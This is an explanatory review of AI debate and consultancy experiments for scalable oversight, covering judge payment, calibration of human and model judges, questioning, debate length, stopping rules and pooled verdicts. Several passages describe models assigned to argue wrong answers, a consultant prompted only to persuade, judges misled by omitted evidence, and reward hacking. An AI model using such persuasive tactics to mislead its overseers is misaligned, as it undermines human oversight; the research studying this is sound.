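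In the third experiment, where the AI also gave its reasoning and judgment, accuracy with the bonus was slightly lower than the 69.8% without it, but again not significantly. These raters may already have been trying their best, or more effort may not have helped them. The bonus rewarded correct answers, so the result doesn't show how a proper scoring rule would affect reported probabilities.

### Comparing payment schemes

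None of the three debate teams randomly assigned judges to different payment schemes to compare them. Parrish and colleagues changed their bonuses partway through, and the other two teams each paid all their judges on the same terms. Research on debate so far seems to lack such a comparison.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) is a related experiment in scalable oversight in which participants interacted with an AI assistant and tried to work out whether it was right. The researchers told them that a second AI would later try to imitate their methods on other questions. One group knew that they would earn £6 if this imitation raised accuracy by at least 10%. The other group expected only to be told about such an improvement and perhaps invited to further studies. The design tests whether the prospect of a bonus matters, but not which payment formula produces honest probabilities.

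An experiment on debate could randomly assign judges to three groups with the same average pay. One group would be paid hourly and told to be well calibrated. The other two would be paid by a quadratic scoring rule, but only one of them would see the numbers behind it. The experiment would need to include both debates and consultancies, since a payment scheme that works when two experts disagree may not work when a judge hears only one.

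Such an experiment could also use a check from Danz and colleagues by adding a few questions with a stated probability, such as the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn in which 70% of the balls are red. Judges' true beliefs about a debate are unknown, so a poorly calibrated judge may be misreporting their beliefs or may be mistaken. The extra questions would help to separate the two, because a judge who reports 95% for the urn has misunderstood the scoring rule.

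## How well judges' confidence tracks their accuracy

The probability a judge reports with a verdict helps identify which verdicts to doubt only if the judge is right more often when more confident. A developer could then accept verdicts given at 95% and send those given at 55% to a second judge, or leave them out of a model's training. Confident errors do the most harm because they pass this filter, and training on the judge's probabilities then gives them the largest rewards.

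Confidence also matters, according to Michael and colleagues, because on some questions the best arguments for both sides may be too complex for the judge to follow. They hope the judge will then stay undecided, so that the debate produces no answer instead of convincing the judge of a wrong one.

### Two measures on ten verdicts

Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, seven of them right, at three levels of confidence:

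| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 20 points | 3 × 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.910 |
| 75% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0 points | 3 × 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.750 |
| 55% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 5 points | 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of verdicts in each band:

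$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr| = 0.4 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.09$$

The Brier score, the average squared error, needs no bands:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2 = \frac{0.910 + 0.750 + 0.505}{10} = 0.217$$

Here *p* is the judge's confidence in the chosen answer, and *o* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The one wrong verdict given at 95% confidence accounts for more than 40% of the total.

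A low calibration error does not guarantee that a judge's confidence is useful. A judge who is right seven times in ten and always reports 70% has a calibration error of zero, but the reports are no help in picking out the doubtful verdicts. Another judge might report 100% on four verdicts, all correct, and 50% on six, of which three are correct. This judge has the same accuracy and calibration error, but a lower Brier score (0.15 compared with 0.21), because the reports separate the sure cases from the doubtful ones.

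Rejecting low-confidence verdicts tests this separation directly. The experimenter sets a confidence threshold, drops every verdict below it, and reports the accuracy of the rest and the share kept, known as coverage. In the table, a threshold of 75% keeps eight verdicts and raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. A threshold of 95% keeps only four, and accuracy is still 75%, so this judge's verdicts at 95% confidence or above are no more accurate than those between 75% and 95%.

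### Human judges who had not read the story

Michael and colleagues sorted final verdicts into bands ten percentage points wide. Calibration error was 0.11 in debates between people and 0.17 in consultancies with people. With GPT-4 as the expert, it was 0.16 in debates and 0.17 in consultancies.

With so few sessions, even a perfectly calibrated judge would show some calibration error. If verdicts were spread evenly across five confidence bands, chance alone would produce an error of about 0.06 over the 154 human debates and 0.07 over the 96 human consultancies. The smaller number of consultancies therefore explains little of the difference between 0.11 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies, though that difference could still be partly due to chance.

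The team also plotted accuracy against confidence, using the probabilities judges gave at every turn. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in all four settings. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. In human debates, final verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for all verdicts. Doubtful gold labels may explain some of this apparent overconfidence, since even a perfect judge would match only about 92.5% of them.

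In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges of debates were underconfident. In static debates, rejecting verdicts below 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. Accuracy before rejection was about 88%, so the rejected verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, though judges' confidence in them was only 55% to 70%.

For every 100 questions, this threshold cuts the number of wrong answers a developer would accept from about 12 to 4. However, 35 questions must then be answered another way, including about 27 that the judge had answered correctly. A developer who finds wrong labels much more harmful than missing ones might still use the threshold.

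At every threshold, the remaining verdicts were more accurate in debate than in consultancy. Brier scores were also better in debate, and both Brier scores and accuracy varied less from judge to judge.

### Human judges with opinions of their own

The human study in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* was about COVID-19, a subject on which people have stronger views than they do about a little-known science-fiction story. The researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective.

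Each judge read a claim, for instance that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less effectively than surgical ones, then marked it true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed, with GPT-4o playing the debaters or the consultant. The models could cite web pages from a collection that contained both reliable information and misinformation. The judge wrote a comment or question after each round and rated the claim again at the end. The researchers kept 448 sessions of each protocol, and each session took about 11 minutes.

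| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Brier score, all judges | 0.272 | 0.231 | 0.266 | 0.335 |

Consultancy hardly changed judges' overall accuracy but made their Brier score much worse, because it raised their confidence. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% in consultancies and 9.9% in debates. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges who had begun with the right one kept it only 49% of the time (40% among mainstream judges).

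Debate improved both accuracy and the Brier score, but judges were still overconfident afterwards, especially above 80%.

The comparison between debate and consultancy is flawed because the debate judges were a more careful group with more practice. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The two sets of judgements started with similar accuracy and Brier scores, so the debate judges did not know much more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing what they read, which would make debate look more helpful than it is.

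In 2026, Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each participant only one session. The claims concerned scientific developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Consultancy again raised confidence without raising accuracy.

People who had read a debate gave the right verdict 61.3% of the time. Verdicts given with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy only to 75.0% and left just 27.6% of verdicts. The other 72% must have been right about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than guessing. In the same study, debate improved accuracy by about four percentage points more for people who were less confident beforehand than for confident people, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

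Reading arguments for both sides does not always improve calibration. In the first study in *Confirmation bias*, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them first read a model-written argument for each possible answer. This group had a worse Brier score (0.376) than the people who saw no such arguments (0.329, p = 0.006), although its accuracy was no lower (73% against 69%).

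The likely explanation is underconfidence. GPT-3.5's answer was right on three-quarters of the questions, and people who had read both arguments moved less towards it. They were better at resisting it when it was wrong but probably less sure of it when it was right. The arguments also included no rebuttals, so this study was a weaker test of debate than the others.

These two Brier scores can't be compared with those in the COVID-19 table. A person who was right 69% of the time and always completely certain would score only 0.31 on that table's scale, so scores this high suggest a different version of the formula. Brier's original version adds up the errors for both answers, which doubles the score.

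### Why the studies disagree

The results of the two experiments with hidden stories differ less than they seem to, since both found underconfidence in debates at moderate levels of confidence. They differ at the top of the scale, where the response format matters. Khan and colleagues capped reported confidence at 95%, which makes judges who are certain look underconfident. Michael and colleagues let judges report 99%, and found overconfidence in the range that a 95% cap partly removes.

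The cap cannot explain all the underconfidence, though. It does not affect verdicts given with 60% or 70% confidence, and those were right about 77% of the time.

The choice of questions may also affect how well calibrated judges appear. Khan and colleagues used only questions whose answers QuALITY's annotators had rated as unambiguous. A judge who confidently picks a defensible answer to an ambiguous question looks overconfident if the dataset records a different answer as correct.

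The COVID-19 study and the one by Carro and colleagues used a different kind of scale, in which participants chose an answer and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Someone who is only guessing may well report 0 on such a scale, although a guess between two answers is right half the time. The COVID-19 judges seem to have given low ratings when they were guessing. The published rates imply that when their first rating was in the lowest band, 0 to 40, they were right 57% of the time before debates and 49% before consultancies.

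This inflates the Brier score. A guess reported as 50% scores 0.25, while a guess reported as 0 scores 0.5 on average. The scores of 0.27 before the sessions therefore don't prove that judges knew less than they thought. The difference between the protocols is more reliable, because judges used the same scale in both.

However, the scale does not explain why judges who gave high ratings were overconfident. If 0 means a coin flip and 100 means certainty, a rating of 80 means a probability of 90%, so these judges were more overconfident than the plots suggest.

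The difficulty of the task probably explains more. Judges who are right 88% of the time and cannot report more than 95% confidence can be overconfident by at most seven points on average, while judges who are right 60% to 70% of the time can be overconfident by far more. People also had some confidence in their views about COVID-19 before the debate, whereas judges of the science-fiction stories nearly always started close to 50%, so their confidence had to come from the debate.

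Differences in scoring are a less convincing explanation. The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used severely penalizes 99% confidence in a wrong answer, which should have discouraged overconfidence at the top of the scale. The calibration training that Khan and colleagues gave their judges may have made them more cautious, but its effect is unknown.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

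Researchers measure a language model's confidence in three ways. They can compare the probabilities it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. They can also ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often it gives the same answer. By this last method, a model that chooses A in nine replies out of ten has 90% confidence in A.

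These methods can disagree. Unlike a token probability, a stated percentage is text that the model writes, and it can follow written reasoning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarises earlier findings that models' token probabilities are fairly well calibrated before assistant training, but that training on human feedback makes them worse. It also reports that stated confidence did better than token probabilities in assistant models on factual questions. However, token probabilities did better in the judges that NYU researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts.

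Khan and colleagues measured GPT-4-Turbo's confidence from its token probabilities on the transcripts from their human test. The model was overconfident under every protocol, while people judging the same debates were underconfident. At equal coverage, its verdicts were more accurate in debates than in consultancies. In consultancies, even its most confident verdicts were not highly accurate. This is worse than overconfidence alone, because a developer can't use a judge's confidence to select more accurate verdicts if the confident ones are no better than the others.

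GPT-4-Turbo was better calibrated on interactive debates, but those transcripts contained comments from the human judge. The team thinks the model probably picked up the judge's opinion from those comments.

The test with swapped answers also showed overconfidence. The model stayed more than 98% confident in a quarter of the cases where the swap reversed its verdict, although only one of two opposite verdicts can be right.

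### Newer model judges

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 more recent models on JudgeBench. This dataset has 350 pairs of responses to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is correct and the other subtly wrong, and there is no debate. These are some of the results for stated confidence:

| Judge | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
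|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Most models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were generally better calibrated. This is partly because a model that reports about 90% on everything will have a small calibration error if it is usually right and a large one if it isn't. GPT-4o, for example, often reported 90% to 100% but was right only half the time.

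The size of the errors should be treated with caution because four of the 14 models were only 20% to 42% accurate, which is worse than guessing between two responses should produce. Something other than weak judgement must have lowered their scores, and it would also have made them look more overconfident.

No single method of measuring confidence was best for every model. GPT-4o's calibration error was 0.39 with stated confidence, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with ten repeated answers. For Mistral-Nemo, the weakest model, the error was lower with token probabilities (0.65) than with stated confidence (0.74). Experimenters therefore have to test each judge with the method they plan to use.

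Debating seems to make models even more confident. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on policy questions between ten models and privately asked each debater after every speech how likely it was to win. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the last ones. In 61.7% of debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance, although only one could win. When a model debated a copy of itself and was told its chance was exactly 50%, its confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. These figures may not apply to judges, who have no side to defend, but they suggest that a debater's stated confidence is poor evidence for the judge.

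### Correcting a judge's confidence

If an experimenter knows how often a judge is right at each level of confidence, they can replace each confidence the judge reports with the judge's actual accuracy at that level. For the ten verdicts above, 95% would become 75% and 55% would become 50%. This would reduce the calibration error on those verdicts to zero and the Brier score from 0.217 to 0.200. In practice, ten verdicts are far too few for this, and the experimenter would have to check the new numbers on other cases.

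A common method for models, temperature scaling, uses a single number *T* to shrink all the probabilities towards 50%:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

Temperature scaling with *T* = 2 lowers a confidence of 99% to 91% and 75% to 63%. Tian and colleagues note that the method works less well for large models. It also doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a developer who keeps the most confident half will keep the same verdicts, with the same accuracy. Temperature scaling can therefore help when the probabilities serve as training rewards, but it can't fix a judge whose confidence is no higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones.

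*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate from a judge's internal activity how likely its verdict is to be right. Across several model families, the probes were substantially better calibrated than the judge's stated confidence or confidence estimated from repeated answers, and they needed about a tenth of the computing power. Because a probe doesn't start from the judge's reported confidence, it can also change which verdicts rank as doubtful.

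All these corrections need cases with known answers, so the developer has to fit the correction on one task and use it on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) examines this transfer for model judges, keeping the judge and its responses fixed, and points out that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested it. The human results show how the transfer could go wrong, since a correction that raises the reported confidence of the underconfident judges of science-fiction debates would make the overconfident judges of COVID-19 claims more overconfident.

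Developers can also choose the rejection threshold from measured errors, without adjusting the judge's probabilities. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the developer sets an acceptable error rate, such as 5%. The method then uses human-labelled cases to find an uncertainty threshold that keeps the judge's errors within that rate among the cases it decides. When the judge's uncertainty is above the threshold, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it passes the case to a person.

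The threshold makes up for overconfidence because it is based on how often the judge was wrong. If even the most confident verdicts are unreliable, the judge will abstain on most cases. But the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Training the debaters breaks this assumption because their arguments keep changing, so the developer would have to label new debates and reset the threshold as training goes on.

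## Judges who ask questions and decide when the debate ends

Besides giving the verdict, a judge can be allowed to question the debaters and decide when the debate ends. Michael and colleagues let their judges do both. Khan and colleagues let some judges ask questions but fixed the length of every session.

| Protocol | Who asks questions | Who ends the session |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, pilot debates without judge interaction | Nobody | The debaters, by agreement |
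| Michael and colleagues, main experiment | The judge | The judge |
| Khan and colleagues, static debate | Nobody | Fixed at three rounds |
| Khan and colleagues, static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | Fixed at three rounds |
| Khan and colleagues, interactive debate and consultancy | The judge | Fixed at three rounds |

In the main experiment by Michael and colleagues, the judge writes up to 750 characters after each round, for instance to ask a question or to tell one side what it still has to prove. The debaters can also see the judge's current probability. The judge sees the new speeches only when both are finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

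In the interactive protocols of Khan and colleagues, three rounds give the judge two chances to ask something and get an answer.

### Debates in which the judge only watches

Michael and colleagues decided to let judges speak after running pilot debates in which judges had to stay silent. In those pilots, debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point well enough, so an opponent could draw them into arguing it again. Judges were sometimes confused about basic facts that nobody explained. The debates also often ended too early, because honest debaters overestimated the strength of their arguments. The team suggests this was the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty of imagining how a case looks to someone who doesn't know what you know.

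These pilots showed that debates were harder to follow when judges stayed silent, but the team reports no accuracy figures for them, so it is unclear whether silent judges reached more wrong verdicts.

### Questions in debates

In 2024, Khan and colleagues directly compared interactive debates with static ones, in which the judge reads a finished transcript. Their human judges were exactly as accurate in both. This surprised the team, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever they are most unsure about, which the debaters might otherwise not cover.

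The test could easily have missed a small benefit. With about 240 verdicts per protocol, the difference between protocols has a margin of error of roughly six percentage points. Judges also had little room to improve, since they were already right 88% of the time in static debates, and people who can read the whole story are right about 89% of the time on questions like these.

Another possible reason is that questions don't address the most common cause of error. In two thirds of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. A judge who hasn't read the story can ask for better evidence, but often doesn't know what to ask for. The opponent does know, and already points out what the other side has left out. A question also helps both debaters, because the one defending the wrong answer learns what worries the judge and can prepare a reply.

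Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the debaters in debates on 400 questions from the QuALITY dataset, then gave the same transcripts to each of their model judges. All the judges were less accurate than with static debates. This may be partly because most of them were reading answers to another model's questions, which may not have addressed what those judges were uncertain about. That can't explain the whole drop, because GPT-4-Turbo also did worse when it was the final judge.

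Later teams mostly dropped judge questions from debates. Kenton and colleagues left them out because of these results and let the judge question only the consultant. In 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reported preliminary runs with Qwen3.5-122B in which judge questions had no significant effect on accuracy. Its main experiment also omitted them.

### Questions in consultancies

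Judges have more reason to ask questions in a consultancy, where nobody else will bring up the evidence that a dishonest consultant leaves out. But Khan and colleagues found that judges failed to get this evidence in 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. Judges usually asked for contrary evidence, but when none appeared, they couldn't tell whether an honest consultant had none to show or a dishonest one was hiding it.

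A consultant can deny that there is any evidence for the other answer, so participants in the experiment by Michael and colleagues recommended asking for evidence *against* it, which the consultant has to produce. They also suggested asking the consultant to explain randomly chosen passages, since a dishonest consultant might then contradict their own account.

A judge is unlikely to find a particular passage through random requests, though, because a consultant can quote only 500 characters per turn, less than 2% of an average story. In the consultancy about "The Cool War", the judge asked for the beginning and the end, but the scene in which Pashkov plants the Cubans' invoice comes about halfway through.

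The judge had a better clue in an earlier speech, where the consultant had quoted Pashkov slipping an invoice into his pocket during the arms sale. The judge never asked what Pashkov did with it. The consultant could have lied, but would have had to invent a use for the invoice instead of just leaving the scene out.

AI debaters can be easier to expose than human ones. The same participants advised asking an AI debater to summarise the whole story, because its training may lead it to reveal evidence against its own side. In a debate about "The Cool War" between two copies of GPT-4, the judge asked for a summary with quotations, and the debater defending the wrong answer quoted evidence against its own side, the passage about the invoice in the stolen car. However, it presented the frame-up as another way of making trouble for the Americans, and the judge's estimate stayed at 50%.

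Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether questioning a consultant helps model judges. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds, with a model asking questions between rounds, and judges were more accurate when there were more rounds. Judges became less willing to believe both correct and incorrect consultants, but the drop was larger for incorrect ones. The team hypothesizes that further questions make the judge less deferential. The extra rounds also added speeches and quotations, so testing this would require a version without questions.

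Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one-round and three-round consultancy. With only one round, the consultant has no chance to answer the judge's questions, so this result suggests that the answers given in three rounds did little to help their judges.

Questioning did much worse in a 2025 study by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues. They measured how much an expert gains by arguing for the true answer. A single speech with no questions scored 1.23, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for consultancies in which GPT-4o-mini could question the expert. They conclude that interaction makes the judge easier to manipulate.

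But the two conditions also used different instructions. The expert who gave a single speech got the prompt written for debaters, which mentions an opponent arguing for the other answer. The consultant was told that the correctness of its arguments doesn't matter and that its sole goal is to convince the judge. That instruction could have made its speeches more misleading even without any questions. Giving both experts the same prompt would separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of the questions.

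Who asks the questions doesn't seem to matter much when the judges are human. Khan and colleagues found no significant difference between consultancies in which human judges asked their own questions and those in which they read GPT-4-Turbo's questions and the answers. Both versions included questions, so the comparison doesn't show how human judges would do without them.

### How many rounds a debate needs

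Judges who could choose when to stop ended human debates after 2.7 rounds on average and human consultancies after 4.0. With GPT-4 as the expert, the averages were 3.8 and 4.2. Judges tend to continue when they are unsure, so consultancies ran longer partly because they were harder to judge. Comparing short and long sessions would therefore not show whether extra rounds help.

Setting the length of the debate in advance makes for a fairer test. When Khan and colleagues ran debates of up to six rounds, model judges were most accurate after one or two. GPT-4-Turbo remained about as accurate in longer debates, but weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate.

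The team infers that the debater with the wrong answer becomes more persuasive as the debate goes on, but another of its measurements is evidence against this. In best-of-N sampling, GPT-4-Turbo rated the incorrect debater's drafts as less convincing in each successive round and the correct debater's as more convincing. However, it compared those drafts with a dummy reply, so the ratings don't show how the two real speeches compared. The weaker judges may also have lost track of a long exchange, since a six-round debate can run to 1,800 words at the usual word limit.

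A third speech did help the weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, but that judge read only one solution, one critique and one rebuttal, with the critique and rebuttal each limited to 150 words or fewer. The debaters were also learning from the verdicts, so they could discover how to use the extra speech, and this training may matter more than the number of speeches. Kenton and colleagues also found no difference between one round and three in debates. They call this a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method, but note that training might teach models to use later rounds better.

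Extra rounds may also have had so little effect because the questions were too simple. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues found no significant difference between two and four turns in debates about school mathematics. They point out that, according to the theory behind debate, longer exchanges help only on more complex problems. A judge gains nothing from later objections if the first one already settles the question.

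### What another round is worth

The judge's score in the experiment by Michael and colleagues is the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time the judge continued. A calibrated judge with confidence *p* who stops now can therefore expect to lose

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This quantity, called entropy, measures the judge's remaining uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit when the judge is at 50% and zero when the judge is certain. Another round is worthwhile if the judge expects it to reduce entropy by more than 0.05 bits.

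Suppose a judge is 80% sure and expects to be 90% sure if the debate continues. The entropy would fall from 0.72 to 0.47, a gain of 0.25 bits, which is worth five rounds. A calibrated judge can't expect to become more confident in the same answer, though, because then they should already be more confident in it now. They expect to end at 90% for one answer or the other. In this case, that means keeping their current answer seven times in eight and switching once:

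$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 90\% + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 10\% = 80\%$$

Extra rounds are valuable because they might change the judge's verdict. If nothing the debaters could say would change it, a calibrated judge would usually have little reason to ask for another round.

The next table shows how this incentive shrinks as confidence grows. The values in the third column apply if further rounds would eventually settle the question completely. The last column gives the confidence the judge must expect to have in one answer or the other after one more round for that round to be worthwhile.

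| Confidence now | Remaining uncertainty | Most rounds worth paying for | Confidence needed after one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 20 | 63.1% |
| 80% | 0.72 bits | 14 | 82.4% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 9 | 91.5% |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 5 | 96.1% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1 | 99.7% |

At 99%, hardly any further round pays.

To see what judges actually learned, the team compared their first and last probabilities on the right answer:

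$$\text{bits per round} = \frac{1}{\text{rounds}}\,\log_2\frac{\text{final probability}}{\text{initial probability}}$$

Human debates averaged a gain of 0.09 bits per round, nearly twice the penalty for each round. At that rate, gaining 0.25 bits would take almost three rounds and incur a total penalty of about 0.14, so a judge who is 80% confident would still benefit from continuing.

This average is only a rough guide to the value of the next round. It includes the opening speeches, from which the judge probably learns more than from later ones. It also counts wrong verdicts as losses, and confident wrong verdicts weigh heavily.

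The averages for the other settings were 0.01 bits in both kinds of consultancy and 0.00 in debates between copies of GPT-4, so the penalty for a round there was typically larger than what judges learned from it. Participants advised one another at their meetings to consider ending a session with low confidence if they were learning little from a model.

### Verdicts that come too early

Some judges of human debates ended the debate too early. Of the wrong verdicts in these debates, 25% came after a single round, before either side had answered the other. Another 8% came immediately after the judge had changed their mind, so neither side could respond to the new reasoning. In consultancies, the figures were 8% and 4%.

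The judge of the human debate about "The Cool War" avoided this by asking another question after switching sides, and the next speech contained the decisive evidence.

Another round took time and effort, but overconfidence probably also led judges to stop early, because it made continuing seem less valuable than it was. In human debates, verdicts given with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. A judge who feels 99% sure thinks only 0.08 bits of uncertainty remain. If the true probability is 88%, 0.53 bits remain, enough to justify as many as ten more rounds.

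Michael and colleagues propose two remedies: require an extra round after the openings and after any change of mind, or increase the reward for a correct verdict. A required round seems safer because it also works on judges who wrongly believe they have nothing left to learn. A larger reward would mainly help judges who know they are unsure but don't want to spend the time.

Neither remedy could have prevented most of the errors. The two kinds of early stopping account for about 8 of the 24 wrong debate verdicts, so correcting all of them would have raised accuracy from 84% to about 90%. The gain would probably be smaller, because the researchers looked for early stopping only among wrong verdicts. If a quarter of the correct verdicts also came after one round, stopping after one round was no riskier than continuing.

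Khan and colleagues set debates at three rounds, partly to keep judges from stopping too early. Three rounds let each debater criticise the other in the second and defend itself in the third. Of the 16 annotators who answered their survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful.

In a fixed-length debate, neither debater can correct what the other says in the last round, because both speak at the same time. Michael and colleagues argue that debaters have more reason to be truthful when they may always face another round. They suggest this as one reason debate helped their judges but not those in the 2022 experiment on two-turn debate, where each side could reply only once. That experiment also differed in letting judges look at the story and not letting them ask questions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

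### Stopping rules for model judges

Newer work on when to end a debate comes from a related field, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own to reach a better answer. No model has to defend a wrong one. In *Meta-Moderator*, Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that cannot ask questions but reads two debaters' latest answers and either continues the debate, for up to five rounds, or stops it and gives a final answer.

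The moderator learns from separate rewards for a valid format, for stopping at the right time and for a correct final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B in every role, it scored 72.0% on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, compared with 68.8% before training and 63.0% for an ordinary prompted judge. With Qwen 2.5 7B, training raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 13.8% to 29.4% but slightly lowered its score on general knowledge. These scores reflect both better stopping and better choices between answers.

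The reward for timing would not work in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran. The moderator is rewarded for stopping as soon as either debater has the right answer and for continuing otherwise. In those debates, the experimenter assigns one debater the right answer and the other the wrong one at the start, so the moderator would learn to stop immediately. Rewarding the moderator with the human judges' score, including the penalty for each round, would avoid this problem.

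*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a statistical rule instead of training to decide when a debate ends. After each round, a model scores how closely the debaters agree, from 0 to 1. The rule is based on Wald's sequential test, which adds up evidence until it is strong enough to keep the chance of error within chosen limits. The rule saves computation but does not itself improve the answers. Debaters with assigned answers never agree, so agreement scores would be useless for deciding when to end their debates.

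A judge could apply the same test to their own probability. If they started at 50% and accepted a 5% chance of error either way, they would stop when they reached 95% for one of the answers. Under this rule, unlike under the charge, a judge stuck at 50% would never stop, so the debate would need a maximum length. The rule would also be only as reliable as the judge's confidence.

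## Panels of judges and pooled verdicts

An experimenter can also have several judges decide the same question and combine their verdicts, usually by majority vote. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet was already studying how to turn a jury's votes into a verdict, as *when consensus acquits* recounts.

### When a majority beats a single judge

Suppose three judges each pick the right answer with probability *p*, and their errors are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

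$$P(\text{majority right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of three | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89.6% | 96.7% |
| 45% | 42.5% | 39.2% |

Pooling judges' votes improves accuracy only if the judges are better than chance to begin with. A panel of judges who are each right 80% of the time is more accurate than any one of them, but if each is right only 45% of the time, the panel is less accurate than a single judge and gets worse as more judges are added.

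The judges' errors also have to be at least partly independent. Suppose that a misleading quotation fools every judge on one question in ten, and that on the others each judge is independently right 88.9% of the time. Each judge still averages 80%, but a majority of three now reaches only 86.9%, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90%.

A panel can use rules other than a bare majority. According to *when consensus acquits*, ancient Jewish law required a majority of one to acquit a defendant but a majority of two to convict, because a wrongful conviction was the worse error. A developer who fears wrong labels more than missing ones could accept a label only if all three judges agree. If the judges are independent and each is right 80% of the time, they would agree on 52% of the questions, and 98.5% of those labels would be right.

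### Three votes from the same model

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates on 400 questions, several times per question, and took the majority verdict. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are, to 0.8 so that the votes could differ. Using three votes raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points and removed 19% of the errors. Adding more votes did not improve accuracy further.

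These figures imply that a single vote was wrong about 21% of the time. Three independent votes at that error rate would have raised accuracy by almost 10 points. The actual gain was smaller, which suggests that a model often repeats its mistake when it judges the same debate again.

In consultancy, pooling lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Khan and colleagues see this as more evidence that consultancy gets worse as the judge gets stronger, but voting could produce the same result without any change in the judge's ability, because a majority believes the consultant more consistently than a single judge does. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time with honest consultants and 20% of the time with dishonest ones, for an average of 55%. Taking the majority of three independent votes would raise the first figure to 97.2% and lower the second to 10.4%, for an average of 53.8%.

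### Pooled verdicts from people

The human test by Khan and colleagues produced four to eight verdicts on each of its 47 questions under each protocol. The team calculated afterwards what groups of these judges would have decided, using four rules:

- take the verdict of the most confident judge
- take the answer that most judges chose
- add up the confidence behind each answer and take the larger total
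- do the same with squared confidences, so that very confident judges count for more

If three judges choose A with 55% confidence each and two choose B with 95% each, A wins by simple majority. B wins if their confidence is added up, by 190 to 165.

All four rules raised accuracy under every protocol, and the two weighted rules did best. They raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. With only 47 questions, one wrong answer lowers accuracy by about two percentage points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

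People gained more from pooling than GPT-4-Turbo did, but the variety in their verdicts may not have come only from the judges themselves. The judges in a group had apparently read different debates about the same question, which was unavoidable in the interactive protocol because each judge's comments shaped what the debaters wrote next. A debater who overlooked the decisive passage in one debate may have quoted it in another. Poor quotations contributed to two thirds of the wrong verdicts in debates, so these differences between debates could explain much of the gain.

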